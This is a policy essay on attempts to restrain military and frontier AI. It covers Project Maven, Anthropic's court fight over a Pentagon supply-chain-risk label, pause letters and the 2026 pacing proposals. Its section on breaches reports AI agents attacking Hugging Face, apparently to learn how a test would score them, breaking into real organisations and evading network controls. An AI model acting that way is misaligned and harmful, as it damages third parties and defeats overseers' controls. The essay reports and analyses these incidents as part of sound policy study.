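The campaign has not yet stopped any major military power from developing, testing, deploying or using an autonomous weapon. It has kept the subject before the UN for 13 years, helped to obtain four General Assembly votes and pressed for the human control that the experts' text now requires. It had no comparable influence on what the governments with the largest programmes built, but its influence on the agenda is credible because those governments openly opposed the campaign and would not have chosen to discuss the subject themselves.

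No restraint is in place yet, so no one can measure how long one would last. A limit under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could be agreed in 2028 at the earliest, and to last, it would have to hold even in a war in which one side could gain by breaking it.

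## Company and employee refusals: from Project Maven to Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the people who build AI have tried to limit its military use by refusing to supply it. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, and it did. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon found other suppliers both times. It also declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and in late November the company was still fighting that label in court.

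### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. Google joined as a subcontractor that September without announcing it. Employees who found out wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 3,000 had signed the letter by early April 2018, and the total later reached about 4,000. About a dozen people resigned.

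Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. The signatories thought this limit would not last, because once the military had the technology it could easily use it to help choose targets. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to press accounts of the meeting, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

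Her remark is good evidence that the protest caused the decision, because she gave the protest as the reason in private. Google was not giving up much money at the time. It told staff the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed managers hoping it would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. Google also depended on engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire.

A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with the principles and partly because the company lacked some required certifications.

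### What Maven became

Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for governments, took over the central role in Maven. The system, now called the Maven Smart System, does far more than label video. It combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and helps officers pass them to units that can strike. Palantir won a $480 million contract for it in 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said Maven had helped find targets for American strikes in Iraq and Syria, which is what the signatories had feared.

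On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. According to a Military Times investigation cited by Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, the likely cause was that Maven had processed old data that still listed the site as a military compound, though it had been a school for over a decade. An outdated record could also have misled officers working without the software, but Wan and colleagues argue that the speed of the process left people little chance to catch the mistake. Google's engineers had no say in this because they had given up their influence over Maven when the company left the project.

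Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that supports national security. Google's competitors had already moved in this direction. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had offered their models to American defence agencies that November. Google's employees also had less power than in 2018. In April 2024 the company had fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

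In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, sometimes in classified systems. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

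In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons when a mistake could be so grave. Better models could therefore weaken his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

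On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (as the Trump administration calls the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

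The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say they were "very close" to a deal.

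### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide how the country uses force, under laws that courts can enforce, but they do not elect Anthropic's executives. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a company with good intentions can forbid lawful uses of its product, so can one that has bad judgement or wants to please a foreign investor. A country that depends on a few AI suppliers would then let them set part of its defence policy through their terms of sale. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that act without human involvement. On this view, the dispute was about who should decide, and the Pentagon could reject the limits even if it never meant to cross them.

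There are also practical objections to Anthropic's limits. Michael told Judge Lin's court that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing a missile attack can't do that. The boundary is unclear because governments have argued for years in Geneva over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A commander who isn't sure what a tool will do has to plan without it. The limits also bind only the United States, because a rival government is unlikely to accept similar ones from its own companies.

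Michael raised another worry on CNBC the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Much of the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers, and he argued that Anthropic is a risk to that chain if it forbids them to use Claude for their Pentagon work.

This is a strong argument for buying AI from another company. It is a weaker defence of the phrase "all lawful uses", because government lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit any class of them. A seller who believes a product will fail at some task also has an ordinary reason to forbid that use. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. To justify banning Anthropic from the supply chain, the Pentagon had to show that the company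 was dangerous as well as uncooperative, and the courts disagreed on this.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| Law | Danger it covers | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Federal district court in San Francisco | Judge Lin struck down the designation on 27 August |
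| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Any person may sabotage or manipulate a product so that it fails to work | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her order left the Pentagon free to do that. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force because the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend it. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights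 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin's final decision in August went further, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and a four-page memorandum in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael dated it 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the action it was meant to support. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not the kind of saboteur the 2010 law covers.

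The government undermined its own case. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought Claude was dangerous. The White House had been discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, since April, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. The government's lawyers also stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation, and conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis to bar military contractors from all business with the company.

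The D.C. Circuit reached a different result under the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the new versions that the Pentagon will need.

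Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. He accepted that the Pentagon had given no warning, but thought this made no difference because it later heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them. Henderson replied that words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law point to deliberate deception. She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

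The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, so the two rulings on the meaning of "risk" can both stand. Katsas's and Lin's accounts of Hegseth's motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas's explains the timing of the threat, since Hegseth's ultimatum concerned the contract term, but Lin's better explains the scale of the punishment. If the government only wanted to remove the risk from military systems, it had no need to order the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or to forbid contractors to use it in their civilian work.

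On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

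### Replacing Claude

In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The Washington Post reported that replacing it during a war took time, and that the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign against Iran after Trump had told agencies to stop. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He expected to finish the move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

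Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. He had an incentive to say this, and it is hard to check. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on any single model. Anthropic's refusal encouraged its customer to sign up several suppliers, so the next company to refuse will probably have less bargaining power.

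On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", which leaves open whether it uses Claude for anything else. He has treated Mythos as a separate, government-wide matter.

### What the rivals agreed to

When Hegseth gave his ultimatum, he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI had just accepted the "all lawful uses" term for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

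The excerpts OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes, but state that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

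He was largely right about the weapons clause, because it prohibits only what the Pentagon already prohibits, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. The surveillance clause goes further, although a contractor could collect a great deal of data on Americans while claiming to be looking for something else. OpenAI also kept some practical control, since it runs the models on its own cloud systems with its own safety software and has engineers with security clearances involved. Anthropic's limits were clearer on paper, but the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

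In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Soon afterwards, the press reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says the system is not meant for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. A similar protest had ended the Maven contract eight years earlier, but by 2026 several competitors were already doing military work, and Google had dropped the principles that employees could once have cited in opposing it.

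These clauses may be the main result of Anthropic's refusal. If the dispute had stayed private, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish its terms or tighten them. But no rival joined Anthropic in refusing, so the Pentagon lost only a few months. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel a company to supply it, or use a worse model.

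### The price of refusing

Anthropic estimated that a full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing. Investors valued it at well over $1 trillion.

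Anthropic could evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but its growth is a poor measure of what the full punishment would have cost. Lin pointed out that, since March, her injunction had blocked the widest bans. Without it, large customers with any military business might have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A smaller company with more of its revenue from defence might not have survived long enough to win in court.

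The law only partly protects companies that refuse. Under Lin's ruling, the government may not punish a company for criticising it, but it can always buy from another supplier. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government may also exclude a company's products from other contractors' military work because of the limits that company sets. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise that contractors using Claude face legal risk until Anthropic wins. Some contractors will therefore probably avoid Claude whatever the final judgment.

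Employees have less protection than companies. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, so it gave the Google staff who lost their jobs in 2024 no claim against the company. In March, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. They argued that the government's actions would discourage the people who understand AI best from debating its dangers. Their support for a competitor suggests that the concern extends well beyond Anthropic, but it did not stop either employer from taking the work.

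### What the refusals held back

Google stopped developing software for Maven in 2019 and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Its employees deserve most of the credit for both decisions. Google dropped the promise after six years and eight months, and within a year it was supplying the Pentagon with a general AI model. Maven continued without a pause because Palantir and others were willing to build it.

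Anthropic's leaders chose to withhold Claude from two uses. The Pentagon rejected those limits after about two years, but Anthropic has kept them. They now restrain the military very little, because it has moved its classified work to companies that accept "all lawful uses". Even if the full D.C. Circuit rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude or ask its other suppliers for stricter terms.

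## The campaign to slow frontier AI, 2023–2026

Google and Anthropic refused some kinds of military work, but neither stopped building more capable AI. Since 2023 other campaigners have tried to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time. They asked for a six-month halt in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked only for the tools a slowdown would need. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that year, mostly after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

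### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to every AI laboratory. The signatories asked the laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the companies would not agree. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first thousand or so to sign, and the total later passed 30,000.

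No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail. He said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company might have lost little by agreeing to pause. Google was already working on Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared.

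Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers would have had no good use for the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their safety to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He is not neutral, since Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. Companies could also have written safety rules without dangerous models to study. But his point about research is reasonable, and it helps explain why he rejected a pause in 2023 and called for a slowdown in 2026.

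Governments responded more than companies did to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. In July seven companies gave the White House voluntary promises to test their models before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November 28 countries, including the United States and China, discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in Britain. None of these measures limited how capable a model could be. The letter helped make the subject respectable, although the sudden popularity of ChatGPT probably did more.

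Official interest then fell quickly, as Whittlestone describes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. By early 2025 the British "AI Safety Summit" had become the Paris "AI Action Summit", where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### A proposed ban and a withdrawn pledge

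The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, reported over 50,000 signatories in its newsletter and described them as a bipartisan coalition. They included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

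No government adopted the ban, and no leading developer accepted it. The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how officials would recognise a project heading for superintelligence. These omissions let people who disagreed about nearly everything else sign the same statement, but left officials with nothing they could enact.

Four months later, Anthropic withdrew the most concrete promise any leading developer had made. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind them. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two days later Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms,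 so Anthropic kept its limits on military use of Claude.

As in the two-state example, holding back helps little if rivals build anyway, and a careful company that stops also leaves the lead to less careful ones. But a promise that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead stops applying when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic later pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

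Although Anthropic had stopped promising to pause its training, it still held back a release. It kept its Mythos model from the public between February and June, and Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead.

### The employees' letter, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, later reported 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor.

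In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs worried that AI would soon do much of the research needed to build better AI, while competition kept every company from slowing down. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast this automated research advances, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request as preparation for future coordination in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees argued that no company or country can slow things down alone.

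The day after the letter appeared, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The headline's comparison is apt because the signatories were asking for a way out of the trap in the two-state example. They wanted better ways to check a rival's conduct, and did not try to convince officials that AI was more dangerous than those officials thought. Chief executives could sign such a request without giving up anything, which explains much of its support and limits what the signatures prove.

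Before the employees published their letter, the US government had already shown that it could hold back a model. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because they thought it had similar capabilities. These limits affected deployment, not training. Officials imposed them for security reasons after judging what the models could do.

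### Amodei's plan and its critics

On 12 September Amodei went further than the employees had, writing that companies must improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

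Amodei did not want companies to stop training. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators the same sort of ongoing access its employees have, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law can forbid rivals from jointly restricting output. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

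Altman agreed that developers should pace their work on frontier AI and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Political leaders were less welcoming. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The charge was partly fair. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.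 A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain by agreeing. The Baruch Plan had a similar weakness, because the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had their bombs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

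Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days, which he called a first step. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

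In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the fourteen-day wait is far too short. He had already compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a cliff in thick fog at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, and after the sequel he raised the 50 to 85. Anthropic's recent release schedule supports him. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks apart. Fourteen days is a fifth of that gap, while the wait Amodei recommends for everyone would take up most of it or exceed it.

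Outsiders also cannot verify the delay. The Tech Trenches post notes that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining, and that the company had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, before its stock market listing. The writer still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle settle such questions, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies need to protect trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same difficulty between states.

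### What the breaches caused, and what the letters added

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then began to pause some of their work.

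| What the company held back | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks in August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: riskier training tasks and outside hacking tests | Several weeks in the summer | Its models had breached three organisations |
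| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | From late September, until it had confidence in new safeguards | An agent had evaded network controls on 20 September |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | No incident, by its own account |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's August pauses were short enough that it still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Press Trust of India connected OpenAI's September pause to the agent that evaded network controls, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of the successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not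 reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The timing suggests that the breaches caused most of these pauses. Nobody stopped when the signatories of 2023 asked for a halt, before any such breach had occurred. Although the employees of July 2026 did not ask for a halt, OpenAI announced one within three weeks. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, even without a petition.

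Anthropic's delay of its next model is the best evidence that advocacy also had some effect, because the company says no incident prompted the delay. But Amodei was an advocate who could order the delay himself. He had also named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so the breaches influenced the advocacy as well as the pauses.

The AI safety movement had also given rise to METR, which already had the skills to investigate when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Similarly, after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, scientists who could measure fallout were able to dispute the official account. The 2026 letters may also have made it easier for executives to explain a pause to their staff and investors, though no published record shows that this changed a decision.

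### State laws and the White House accord

Advocates have had more success with American states than with the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Several advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

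Legislators in California and New York had wanted stricter laws. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed from the final law. Illinois forbids the use of AI as a therapist and requires employers to tell workers when AI affects decisions about their jobs, but those rules do not cover the training of frontier models.

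Disclosure laws can help outsiders notice danger, but a company can comply without changing much. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. States have had to defend even these modest laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

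On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A few days later he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

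Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It came 17 days after his essay, which suggests that the essay and the breaches together prompted it. The companies agreed to closer monitoring, which some had already offered, but none agreed to a limit on what it may build. The accord also gave an administration that wanted to avoid regulation an easy way to answer demands for it.

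The November midterm elections have not yet changed federal policy. Democrats won control of Congress, but the new members do not take their seats until January, and a law would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) predicts no federal law on AI while Trump is president. Amodei's outline is therefore most useful as a draft for a later government, or for the weeks after a worse incident. Whittlestone advises advocates to have proposals ready for such a moment.

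### The American and Chinese governments

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

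Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the purpose was to prevent misunderstandings between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would start to build a small part of what the employees had requested in July. But he also said the two countries would go on competing for supremacy.

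The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both phrases, but the first is broader. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that chases one soldier, while a rule about major actions might cover only the launch of a large attack. Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of major operations, which suggests the narrower version is closer to what the leaders discussed.

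The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times (2026), drawing on the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He may have meant military AI too, but the report mentions no agreement on military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. Bessent's version is an American official's account of a conversation, and Beijing has not confirmed it.

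Other events that week make an ambitious reading even harder to support. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" and said people had to manage its bad elements carefully. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days earlier his government and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains for AI.

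An incident channel and chip controls are compatible if the American government wants to avoid accidents without slowing its own AI development. The channel helps it avoid accidents, as the crisis centres of the Cold War did, without requiring it to give up any capability. Chip controls slow only China. They may make an agreement harder to reach, although a government that can count and withhold chips also has some of the tools it would need to enforce a joint limit.

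Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, so there was no result to report by early December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington was cutting back the agenda and treating the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting.

### Whether warnings make governments want AI more

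A government told that AI could overwhelm its rivals may decide to build it first. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes this case against the whole campaign, starting with its effect on companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to an institute that warned about superintelligence and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Musk and Sutskever signed a letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI a few months later. Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing safety.

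Landau-Taylor expects officials to react in the same way. He argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide the future, the government will develop AI for military purposes instead of stopping it. He recalls that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether their warnings might speed up AI research. Both already knew the objection and thought it might prove right.

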